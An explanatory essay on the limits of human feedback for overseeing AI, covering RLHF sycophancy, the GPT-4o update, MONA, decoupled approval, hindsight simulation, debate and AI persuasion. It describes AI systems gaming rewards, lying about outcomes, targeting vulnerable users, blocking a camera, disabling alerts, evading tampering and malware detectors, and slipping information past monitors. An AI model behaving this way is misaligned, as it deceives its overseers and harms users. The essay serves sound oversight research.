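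Most people who talk about their problems don't reward a model for encouraging every bad idea, so Williams and colleagues also tested a version of the therapy setting in which only 2% of users did. The model learned to recognise these users from details of their background and encouraged their bad ideas, while giving the rest suitable advice. A simple example shows why so few users are enough. Suppose good advice scores 1 with 98% of users and 0 with the other 2%, and harmful advice scores the reverse. A model that always gives good advice averages 0.98, while one that gives each group what it rewards averages 1. The gain is small, but the 98% never see the harmful answers, so their feedback can't lower the model's score for giving them.

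This also makes the behaviour hard to find. Scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often changed little, and with 2% of users vulnerable they were no different from the original model's. Adding safety examples improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm, even when the examples made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove conversations it judged harmful worked better in some settings. In the booking task, it stopped the trained model from lying about successful bookings, but the model began steering users away from booking instead.

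The simulation determined which users would reward harmful advice, so the results show how such feedback affects training, not how common it is. Real users might notice a missing ticket sooner. Paid raters are also harder to target individually, since the model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer. It can still learn habits that win approval from raters in general.

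### Why training increases agreement

*Sycophancy* is the tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. A rater who shares the user's false belief will sincerely mark agreement as correct, even after seeing the whole answer. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when training on such ratings makes a model more sycophantic. If training changes the model only slightly, it will agree more often when its existing agreeing answers score higher on average than its corrections.

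Suppose a model agrees with mistaken users 30% of the time, and every agreeing answer scores one point higher than every correction. With β set to 1 in the RLHF objective, training makes agreement about 2.7 times as likely relative to correction, so the model ends up agreeing 54% of the time. A model that began by agreeing only 1% of the time would end at about 2.7%. Because training multiplies the starting odds of agreement, it changes little in a model that rarely agrees with mistaken users at the start.

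Stronger training depends more on the highest scores than on the average. Suppose corrections always score 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth scores 5. Agreeing answers then average 0.5, so gentle training slightly reduces agreement. At β = 1, the rare high scores outweigh the rest, and agreement rises from 30% to 71%. Best-of-n sampling has a similar effect, which a developer who checks only average scores would miss.

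In experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often scored agreement above correction, and that this changed the model's behaviour in every configuration they tried. They propose subtracting a penalty from the scores of agreeing answers. The penalty is just large enough to keep sycophancy from rising above its starting level, so any sycophancy the model already had remains.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

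OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update because it flattered users excessively. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data.

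Each change looked beneficial on its own. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It thought the user ratings probably made the problem worse, since they can favour agreeable answers, but it didn't say how much each change contributed.

OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. The model generally did well in tests on prepared prompts, and users seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a new model to a small number of users for comparison. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but none of them explicitly reported sycophancy, and the launch process didn't test for it. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response and later called this the wrong decision.

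The A/B test relied on thumbs up and down, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. These measure much the same thing as the new reward signal, so a model trained to please users was likely to do well on them. OpenAI gave less weight to the testers' doubts, which were more independent evidence.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

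OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy before each launch, give hands-on testing more weight, and in some cases let volunteers try a model early. It also said that problems such as deception or unreliability could block a release even if the A/B results were good. In its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help with advice a user comes to regret, but it can't help if the user never connects the harm with the advice.

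### Tasks on which ratings help

Ratings can also make models more useful. The rise from 49% to 72% in the repeated reading experiment came from a reward model trained on general human preferences rather than a list of correct answers. Once the reward model could read the story, those preferences were enough for it to reward accuracy. In the simulated therapy setting, the 98% of users who valued good advice continued to receive it. OpenAI still describes its thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as often useful, because a thumbs down usually means something went wrong.

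These cases differ most clearly from the failures in whether the rater can compare the answer with something. A user can easily judge a summary of a meeting she attended, or a chart of figures she knows. A model's report that it has booked a flight is much harder for her to judge, because it looks the same whether or not it's true.

The rater also needs enough time to make the comparison. Wen and colleagues' readers had the passage in front of them, but few people could read 5,000 tokens carefully in three minutes. Even before the model was trained with RLHF, these readers approved more than 40% of its wrong answers. The students, who had ten minutes and could run the programs, approved about 30% of the wrong ones.

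The effect of training also depends on whether the model can earn a good rating honestly. In the original reading experiment, the model usually couldn't have known the answer, and in the booking task the tool always failed, so training could improve only how the result looked. When a model often succeeds, training can reward real success, but the CUDA agent shows that the model may still learn to hide its remaining failures.

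Some users also like answers that are bad for them. A user who wants encouragement to take drugs can read the whole reply, and making it more complete wouldn't necessarily change his rating. He might rate it differently after living with the consequences.

Many tasks have some parts that the user can judge and others that she can't. The manager can see whether the order page has become faster, but not whether the agent checked the tax report before it deleted the table. Her ratings will make the agent better at speeding up the page. But if checking the report takes time, or leads the agent to drop a plan she would have liked, her ratings will also train it to skip the check.

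## Approving an action before or after its outcome is known

If the manager rates the deletion in the autumn, she has only the agent's description to judge it by. If she rates it in April, she can check whether the tax report still works, which seems a good reason to wait. But she learns about results through alerts, logs and reports, and the agent may be able to change all of these. An agent rated in April can get a good rating by keeping the table, or by making the report fill in the missing records with plausible figures so that nobody notices they are gone.

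An overseer who rates an action before its outcome is known may believe a false promise about the consequences, but waiting gives the agent a reason to control what she sees in the meantime. Researchers at Google DeepMind have concentrated on the danger of rating late and a group at Princeton University on the danger of rating early, and they propose opposing remedies.

### Single-step and multi-step reward hacking

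In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) divide reward hacking into two types. In *single-step* reward hacking, the agent gets a high reward for one undesired action, such as agreeing with a mistaken user. In *multi-step* reward hacking, the agent follows an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to earn a high total reward.

Suppose an alert tells the manager at once when a deletion breaks a scheduled report. The agent first decides whether to switch the alert off, then whether to delete the table or add memory to the server. The manager rates each step as soon as the agent has taken it. She slightly dislikes losing the alert, and she takes silence after a deletion as proof that nothing used the table. If the tax report does use it, her ratings are:

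| What the agent does | First step | Second step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the alert, adds memory | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Keeps the alert, deletes the table | 0 | −60 | −60 |
| Switches off the alert, adds memory | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Switches off the alert, deletes the table | −1 | 10 | 9 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the total reward over all steps. The agent therefore learns to switch off the alert and delete the table, even though the manager rated switching off the alert lower than leaving it on.

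Farquhar and colleagues argue that multi-step hacks can be much harder to detect. There are more possible sequences than single actions, and an early step can spoil the evidence the overseer uses to judge a later one. A long strategy can also lead to situations no person has seen before.

### Decoupled approval

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) considers agents that can alter the ratings they receive. An agent normally receives a rating for the action it has just taken. If that action tampers with the rating, the agent never receives an honest rating of it.

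The method separates the action the agent takes from the action the overseer rates. At each step, the agent picks two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks the overseer to rate the other, called the *query*. Training uses only that rating.

This helps in Christiano's example, where doing X raises all of Hugh's ratings by 0.2 and so hides his preference for Y. Under decoupled approval, let p be the chance that the agent does X. Because the query doesn't depend on what the agent does, the average ratings are:

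Query about X: 0.5 + 0.2p

Query about Y: 0.6 + 0.2p

Y stays 0.1 ahead whatever p is. Uesato and colleagues prove more generally that, under a common training method, tampering that adds the same amount to every rating does not change the average training update.

The method was tested in a simulated room where an agent collected apples. The distance between two blocks in the room encoded the agent's feedback as a number, so the agent could change its feedback by pushing or throwing a block. An episode counted as tampering if the feedback was ever wrong by more than 10.

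| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average score on the real task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action just taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards that the agent cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The penalty failed because the agent evaded the detector by moving each block a little at a time. Most of the improvement came from approval without decoupling. An agent that counts only its immediate rating doesn't seek out the blocks, so it tampered only when it came across one on its way to the apples. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering.

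The simulated overseer was unusually well informed because its approval came from a network that had already learned the task from the true rewards. A human overseer would have to judge what would have followed from an action nobody took, which Uesato and colleagues think may be harder than judging the results of a real action.

The proof also fails for actions that specifically raise their own ratings, such as showing Hugh the argument that makes him adopt alien values. As in Christiano's design, training discourages showing the argument if the agent rarely does it, but encourages it once the agent does it often enough. Uesato and colleagues suspect the method may still work when such actions are rare enough at each step.

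Decoupling protects a rating from interference, but the overseer learns nothing new from it. A manager who hasn't heard about the tax script gives the deletion a 3, whether the agent has just done it or is only asking to do it.

### How MONA assigns credit

MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It changes which rewards count when training adjusts an action. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action that maximises

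r(now) + γ × r(next step) + γ² × r(the step after) + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. MONA chooses the action that maximises

r_I(now) + r_A(now)

Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's approval, which is her forecast of how much the action will help later. An action gets no credit for anything later steps earn. The forecast must also not depend on seeing what the action led to.

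In the alert example, the MONA agent compares −1 with 0 at the first step and leaves the alert on. At the second step it compares −60 with 2 and adds memory. For this to happen, the manager only has to see no merit in switching off the alert, even if she never suspects that anyone would do it to hide a deletion.

If she finds the alert annoying and rates switching it off at 1, the agent switches it off because of that rating, and then discovers that deleting the table earns 10. Farquhar and colleagues accept that an agent can take the first step of a hack by accident, so MONA doesn't guarantee that hacks won't happen. They consider this much less dangerous than training that actively searches for such combinations of steps.

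A MONA agent can still carry out long plans if the overseer sees the value of each step. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best behaviour if her forecast equals the reward that the best behaviour would later earn. If she instead forecasts how well a particular expert would do from each point, the agent earns at least as much reward as the expert. It can therefore do better than an agent that only imitates people.

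Their main theorem concerns *instrumental control incentives*. An agent has one over a variable if it could earn more by controlling that variable directly. In a diagram of causes, this means that a chain of arrows leads from the agent's action, through the variable, to a reward that counts for that action. When an agent chooses its action at step i of a task with T steps:

- An ordinary reinforcement learning agent has an incentive to control the states and rewards at step i and at every later step up to T.
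- A MONA agent has an incentive to control the state, the immediate reward and the approval at step i, but no later state or reward.

The ordinary agent gains from switching off the alert because the alert affects a later rating. For the MONA agent, that later rating doesn't count towards the first step. But approval at the current step still counts, so the agent has a reason to make the overseer believe an action will turn out well. The theorem also covers only the incentives that this training creates, and a model may tend to cheat for some other reason.

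### Easy tests and a blocked camera

In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash write ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how well they covered the problem. The program's score was the share of these tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. Both training methods used the same scores, but only ordinary reinforcement learning also rewarded the tests for the program's later success.

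After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was cheating. In one case, the problem was to sort a list of numbers. The agent wrote the same test ten times, using the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. That program is eight characters shorter than one that sorts, so it saves 0.016 points at 0.002 points per character. The MONA agent's program sorted the list.

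Over ten runs of each method, the ordinary agent earned a higher measured reward, but its programs did worse on good tests that it hadn't written. The researchers had instructed the model to act as a bad programmer because it already solved such problems too well for training to improve it. The experiment therefore shows how the incentive works but doesn't measure how often a normal coding agent would cheat.

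In the second experiment, an agent can push two boxes into a hole on a four-by-four grid. It gains 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 for each move. The designers want only one box in the hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects one going in. But the agent can block the camera with a box and then push both boxes in. An episode lasts at most 50 moves, so this hack earns at least 1.5 points, while the intended behaviour earns less than 1.

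The MONA agent didn't block the camera when it was trained with exact forecasts of how useful each move was for the intended task. Blocking became more common when the researchers let the agent take more future steps into account. When they added random errors to the forecasts, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task well. Even with large errors, they could find a number of steps that let it do the task well without blocking the camera. In another run, MONA trained an agent that always blocked the camera to stop doing so.

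In a third experiment, on loan decisions, a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to pass forbidden information to itself at a later step without alerting a monitor, but a model trained with MONA did not.

### Replacing exact forecasts with a learned overseer

The camera experiment used forecasts that no real overseer could give. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, examined the data that the DeepMind team had released and then tried a less perfect overseer:

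| Training method | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning (released data) | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval (released data) | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned overseer (Heath's pilot) | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows confirm the contents of the original team's data, but they don't independently repeat the training. For the third row, Heath trained two simple classifiers on sampled moves. One estimated the chance that a move belonged to the intended behaviour, and the other estimated the chance that it belonged to a hack. Heath used the difference between the two estimates as approval.

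The agent trained with the learned overseer did not hack, but it usually failed at the task. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. The best run used 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most of the pilot's settings had only one run each. Longer training might produce more of the intended behaviour or bring the hacking back. For now, the strong result depends on an overseer with exact forecasts.

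### From forecasts to outcomes

An overseer can produce her approval in several ways, and some of them let outcomes back in. Farquhar and colleagues list six, roughly from safest to least safe:

| Where the approval comes from | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how she would finish the task herself, and whether the action would help her | The agent can use only plans that she could carry out |
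| She predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues, without seeing what it does next | She may approve an action whose flaw she can't see |
| She asks a better forecaster, such as a research team or a prediction market | The forecaster may foresee a high score without telling her that a hack will produce it |
| She finishes the task herself, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the result | The agent may steer her into completing a hack without realising it |
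| The agent finishes the task in a simulator, and she uses the result | Any hack that works in the simulator earns approval |
| The agent finishes the task in reality, and she uses the result | The method is now ordinary reinforcement learning |

They expect the second method to be the right one in many cases, since judging a plan is easier than making one and carrying it out. The overseer can also put a lot of work into the forecast, because during training she could spend far longer on a single action than she could while the agent was in use.

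From the fourth method on, approval depends on a result, so the agent can raise its approval by influencing whatever produces that result. Farquhar and colleagues tested a version in which a frozen model (one no longer being trained) finished the task after the agent's action, and the final score was used as the agent's approval. The agent quickly learned to slant its text so that the frozen model gave the answer that scored well, and the multi-step hack returned.

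This happened even though training still considered only one action at a time, so short-sighted training is not enough by itself. If the manager approves of switching off the alert because the work that followed earned a 10, she credits the first step for a later result, which MONA was supposed to prevent.

The order of the list rests mostly on argument. Farquhar and colleagues left measuring how safety changes from one method to the next to others, and Heath's pilot is too small to show whether the order is right.

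### What MONA leaves unsolved and what it costs

MONA doesn't prevent single-step reward hacking. In the programming experiment, the agent could still write a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer without solving the problem. Farquhar and colleagues argue that designers can detect this kind of hack more easily, provided they make each step small enough to judge accurately. If one step is an entire database migration, the agent can hide a lot in it, and a large search over possible migrations will favour those with faults the manager can't see. A very capable agent might do unacceptable damage even in a short step.

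MONA also makes an agent unlikely to learn good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. In the second game of its match against Lee Sedol, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move that top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer judging the move in advance would probably have rated it poorly. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so a strange strategy that wins is a good one. But when the reward is imperfect, a strange strategy with a high reward may be brilliant or may exploit a mistake in the reward, and MONA makes the agent unlikely to learn either kind.

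Because of this drawback, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025. They thought developers could probably still notice reward hacking and correct it before it did catastrophic harm, and advised them to improve their monitoring first. They made an exception for developers who can't tolerate even rare hidden failures and don't trust their monitor to find them all.

Monitoring can also make matters worse if developers train against it. In one hypothetical case, an agent told to make money discovers that it can send ransomware, and a scanner catches the malicious code. If the scanner's verdict becomes part of the reward, ordinary reinforcement learning may teach the agent to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. A MONA agent has no reason to learn this, because compressing the code doesn't look more useful to the overseer.

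### Ratings after simulated consequences

Forecasts have their own weakness, because the AI can influence them too. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies chatbots that give advice. When a customer rates a shopping assistant at the end of the conversation, her rating depends partly on her expectations, which the assistant has just shaped. The assistant can therefore earn a better rating by making her too optimistic.

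In Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, a person rates the assistant only after seeing a simulated outcome. Suppose an assistant tells a customer that a television has 8K resolution when it doesn't. The claim raises her rating if she gives it immediately, but lowers it if she first learns that the television she bought lacks 8K.

The simulator can run without access to the conversation, so nothing the assistant says can make it show a better outcome. The simulator may make mistakes, but they don't depend on what the assistant said, so the assistant gains nothing by trying to encourage them.

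In the main setting, the assistant could see the features of three products and the customer could not. The customer asked questions and then bought one product or none. Liang and colleagues measured the real benefit of the decision as follows:

- Buying nothing scored 0.
- Buying a product that didn't meet the customer's requirement scored −1.
- Buying a suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

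A customer who pays $1,250 when a suitable product costs $1,000 therefore scores 0.8.

For training, a large language model played the customer, simulated the outcomes and gave the ratings. In one comparison, a small model trained on immediate ratings had an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but an average benefit of −0.71. When it was trained on ratings given after the simulated outcomes, satisfaction was 0.41 and benefit was 0.18. Benefit was still 0.12 when the assistant's own model, which was less accurate, simulated the outcomes.

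The researchers then tested two trained assistants on 200 people, 100 for each assistant. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 after making their decision. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating.

| Measure | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
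| Satisfaction after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two assistants almost equally until they learned what they had bought. For the assistant trained on immediate ratings, the first rating did not correlate significantly with the real benefit. A developer who collected only that rating would have had no reason to prefer the better assistant.

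These were imaginary purchases, and a single fact settled whether each was a success. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture processes with many stages. They also show mathematically that the comparison between two behaviours gets more accurate as the rater sees further ahead. If the rater sees N steps of consequences, the error is at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

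With γ at 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit falls from 9 with no hindsight to 3.1 with ten steps of hindsight and 0.05 with fifty. The formula covers only consequences that arrive too late for the rater to see, and it assumes that she correctly judges those she does see.

### Choosing when to rate

Farquhar and colleagues reply that Liang's method deals with a single-step hack, and that their test with the frozen model shows how hindsight can reintroduce multi-step hacks. For future superhuman systems, they think it is safer to use forecasts and find other ways to stop single actions from misleading the overseer.

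The two sets of results are compatible. A shopping assistant can't change a television's resolution, and the simulated outcome shows the customer the fact that the assistant misstated. In the test with the frozen model, the final score rewarded the forbidden behaviour, so a better view of that score couldn't expose the hack.

Judging an action in hindsight is therefore better when the outcome reveals the likely fault and the AI can't influence how the overseer learns of it. Advice about products, restaurants or courses often meets these conditions. So does a program that developers can run on tests the agent neither wrote nor saw. In these cases, relying on a forecast ignores good evidence and rewards the AI for making its actions sound promising.

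Approving an action based on a forecast of its outcome is the better choice when an agent works through many steps and can affect the logs, alerts or people the overseer relies on to learn the results. It suits tasks where the overseer can judge each step, and where a hidden failure would be worse than a missed opportunity. One example is an agent with access to a company's monitoring system.

The database deletion is harder to judge, because neither method helps much on its own. In the autumn the manager forecasts a value of 3. A week later the page is faster and nothing has gone wrong, but she still can't tell whether the tax report will work in April. She could simulate the outcome by running the report on a copy of the database without the table. She would discover the missing records the same day, provided the agent doesn't control the copy or the test. This works only if somebody thinks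 of running that report.

Developers can also use outcomes without turning them into rewards. Uesato and colleagues suggest using a tampering detector to decide whether to deploy a system. An agent that never trains against the detector gets no practice in evading it. The protection weakens if developers keep retraining until some version passes, because this selects for tampering that the detector misses.

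## Replacing an uninformed overseer with an informed one

If the manager doesn't know that the tax report reads the table, someone can help her find out before she answers, or the agent can predict what she would say if she knew and act on that. Helping her takes time, and she may still misjudge what she learns. Acting on a prediction takes none of her time, but she never confirms it, so a mistake may go unnoticed.

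### Smaller questions and hostile critics

*Decomposition* divides a question the overseer can't answer into smaller ones she can. The manager can't tell whether it is safe to delete a table, but she could probably tell whether one short script reads it, especially if an AI model marks the lines to look at. If the company has 100 scripts, she and her helpers answer that question for each one, and the deletion is safe if every answer is no.

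However, if each of the 100 checks wrongly reports a use of the table 1% of the time, 63% of harmless deletions will set off at least one false alarm. The list of questions may also leave out the one that matters. If the tax report runs from a spreadsheet on an accountant's laptop, and no question covers that spreadsheet, the company will lose its records even if all 100 answers are correct.

Dividing an AI's advice into parts doesn't necessarily help people spot its errors. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested several ways of dividing advice that an AI drew from more than one kind of data. The AI was right 75% of the time. Across the four versions, each percentage-point increase in how often people followed good advice came with a 0.88-point decrease in how often they overrode bad advice. The decrease would have been 1 point if people had simply agreed with the AI more often, regardless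 of its advice. The format changed how much people trusted the AI, but hardly changed how well they told its good advice from its bad. This is only indirect evidence about decomposing a task into smaller ones, because the experiment divided the advice by type of data.

A *critic* is a second AI model that looks for faults in what the first one proposes. It can search hundreds of scripts and give the manager one line to read, so she has to check a fault instead of finding it. This helps only if real faults convince her more often than imaginary ones. In the earlier example, plan P deletes the table and gains 10, or loses 60 if the fault exists, as it does one time in ten. Plan S keeps the table and gains 2. Suppose the critic makes a convincing objection in 80% of the cases where the fault exists and in 5% of those where it doesn't:

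| What the manager hears | Chance that the fault exists | Value of P | Plan she approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A convincing objection | 64% | −34.8 | S |
| No convincing objection | 2.3% | 8.4 | P |

With the critic, the average gain is 7.6, compared with 3 when the overseer judges alone and 9.2 when she knows everything the agent knows. If the critic were equally convincing whether or not the fault existed, she would learn nothing from its objections and would do best to ignore it.

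The critic also needs access to what the agent has learned. Christiano has suggested training one model as both agent and critic, so that whatever it learns for planning is also available when it answers questions about the plan. The model may still use a fact when planning but not when answering, and he has focused his own research on this problem.

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed *debate* in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model judges which is right. Each system tries to persuade the judge, so each gains by exposing the other's false claims. The manager wouldn't need to know which of the 100 scripts matters, because the system arguing against the deletion would gain by pointing it out to her. Irving and colleagues assume that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

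### One adviser or two opposed advisers

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked judges to choose between two answers to questions about science-fiction stories they couldn't read. Language models that had the story advised the judges and could quote from it, and a tool marked whether each quotation appeared in the text. In one condition, a single adviser argued for an answer while the judge asked questions. This adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed it would score 50%. In the other condition, two advisers argued for opposite answers over three rounds.

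Two later studies used people who already had beliefs about the subject. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had them judge claims about COVID-19. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, and recruited judges so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. The table gives the share of correct judgements:

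| Judges and subject | One adviser | Two opposed advisers |
|---|---|---|
| People, unread stories (60% unaided) | 78% | 88% |
| Language models, unread stories (48% unaided) | 54% | 76% |
| People, COVID-19 claims | 61.4% before, 60.0% after | 63.2% before, 70.1% after |
| People, little-known technologies | 51.3% before, 48.8% after | 41.3% before, 57.6% after |

Judges did better with two opposed advisers in every row. The gain in the last row is statistically significant but easy to overrate. Those judges started below 50%, so they would have gained about nine points by ignoring their beliefs and guessing. They ended less than eight points above chance. Accuracy rose more, from 45.8% to 65.3%, when Carro and colleagues combined several judges' votes, weighted by each judge's confidence.

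The advisers in the story experiment had a text the judges lacked, and they could prove what it said. Debate has worked less well without such an advantage. Carro and colleagues report in their review of earlier work that debate doesn't consistently beat having the judge answer directly, and that it helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The database case is closer to the story experiment, because a debater who has found the line in the tax script can show it to the manager.

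Developers increasingly use AI models as overseers, but debate is less dependable when the judge is a weaker model. In the 2026 study, reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, although this could be chance, and that of the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. Groups of identical models that discussed the debate afterwards tended to adopt the majority view, and a judge in the minority was more likely to abandon a correct answer than to correct a wrong one. Groups of different models showed the opposite pattern.

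These studies mostly test whether debate helps a judge, but developers can also use the judge's decision as a training reward. Carro and colleagues cite two experiments from 2026 that did this. In one, training improved accuracy on mathematics problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In the other, debate training produced less reward hacking than standard training on an AI model's ratings. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison of four oversight games. For a given gap in ability between overseer and AI, oversight succeeded most often with debate, but it succeeded less often in every game as the AI got stronger.

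### An adviser who is usually right

People who defer to an adviser that is wrong half the time will make many mistakes, but most people use AI systems that are usually right. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied this case with 192 people who answered questions on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. The participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. When asked directly, it had answered three of each person's four questions correctly.

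The participants scored 55% on their own and 71% after talking to the model. They would have scored 75% by accepting all of its answers. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This group scored 73% and the other group 69%, a difference too small to count as evidence of an overall benefit. The group that read both sides moved less towards the model's answer and did better on the questions the model had got wrong. Reading both sides seems to have made people more cautious, which helps when the model is wrong but can lead them to reject correct answers when it is right.

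Another option is to show the overseer the evidence without the AI's conclusion. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this with people who checked the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini. An AI assistant split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers showed different parts of this work to different groups. They concentrated on 280 sentences that the assistant was unsure about. The assistant judged only about 60% of these correctly, which is worse than people did alone.

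Unaided raters were right 69.3% of the time, compared with 73.3% for those who saw only the search results and quotations. The quotations helped when the assistant's own verdict was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Raters who also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict did much better when the assistant was right, scoring about 85%, but worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Showing two opposing cases, each with its own evidence and verdict, neither helped nor hurt.

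A system that used the assistant's verdicts when the assistant was confident, and otherwise the majority view of raters who were shown quotations, reached 91.3% on the full set of 1,918 sentences, compared with 87.7% for the assistant alone. But after the raters had more practice, quotations no longer helped them, and the full explanation, with its verdict and confidence score, made them less accurate.

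This suggests that a list of the lines that read the table would help the manager more than a message saying the deletion is 95% safe. She can judge each line, and an error in the agent's conclusion would mislead her only if it also affected which lines the agent chose. The raters were vulnerable in a similar way, because a genuine quotation can leave out the sentence that contradicts it.

### An agent that argues for its own plan

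An agent that gains from approval has a reason to explain its plan, but it also chooses what to explain. Suppose it can write a convincing case for 95% of safe deletions and 90% of deletions with the hidden fault. Hearing a convincing case then lowers the chance of a fault only from 10% to 9.5%, because the manager would hear one almost as often when the fault is present. Her rating of P should rise from 3 to 3.3. If she instead believes the case and puts the chance of a fault at 1%, she rates P at 9.3, a rise of 6.3 points, although she has learned almost nothing about the table.

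A more persuasive agent makes this worse. Khan and colleagues had their advisers write several arguments and keep the one most likely to persuade. This made an AI judge more accurate when two advisers argued opposite sides, because persuasion helped the adviser with the right answer more than the other, but less accurate when there was only one adviser. An agent that submits its own plan for approval is a single adviser, and training it on approval selects for whatever persuades.

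Current systems are very good at persuading people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human persuaders in almost 19,000 text conversations. The elite debaters included four world champions, chose the policy issues themselves and had about eight hours of paid preparation. AI still shifted people's agreement with a policy by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did. In a separate experiment, where each person could give up to £1 to charity, AI raised 14.7 pence more per person than professional canvassers did.

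AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it gives. It made about 37 checkable claims in each conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across the conditions, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). Their feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones.

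These conversations were about policy and charity, and the AI had instructions to persuade. A manager who can open a script has a better way to check a claim than most participants had. But she can't open 37 scripts in the time she normally gives one request, so a long explanation can lead her to approve a request even if she understands less of the explanation than she would of a short one.

The effect on attitudes also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again, usually about ten months later. This is reassuring for political opinions, which people can revise, but it matters less for permission to delete a table, because the agent needs her agreement only once.

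Experience doesn't reliably make people more careful. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss five reasoning questions with an AI that always argued for the right answer, always argued for the wrong one, or did each half the time. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to rely on the always-right AI 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, the always-wrong AI persuaded participants 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%. These participants didn't know which kind of AI they were talking to, and the manager is in much the same position from the autumn until April.

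The manager can protect herself by not treating the agent's argument as advice. Rewards for informative explanations, which Taylor and Saunders examined, are meant to change what the agent says. A critic rewarded for finding faults doesn't change the agent's incentive, but it gives the manager a response to the agent's argument. She can also ask for the evidence before she reads the recommendation.

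### What a fully informed person would want

Even with good help, the manager will sometimes have too little time or skill to judge a plan. An agent could then act on hypothetical approval, and a philosophical argument supports this as the right target. In 1986 Peter Railton proposed that a person's good is what she would want her actual self to want if she had complete and vivid knowledge of herself and her circumstances and made no mistakes in reasoning.

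Railton gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and wants a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated or that milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids. The informed version is choosing for the actual Lonnie rather than for himself, which matters because their needs may differ. For example, a manager who already knew which scripts read the table would have no need to check, but she would still want her uninformed self to check.

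On this view, what a person's fully informed self would approve of as good for her actual self determines what is good for her. An agent that correctly predicted this hypothetical approval would be tracking her real benefit, and the remaining difficulty would be predicting it.

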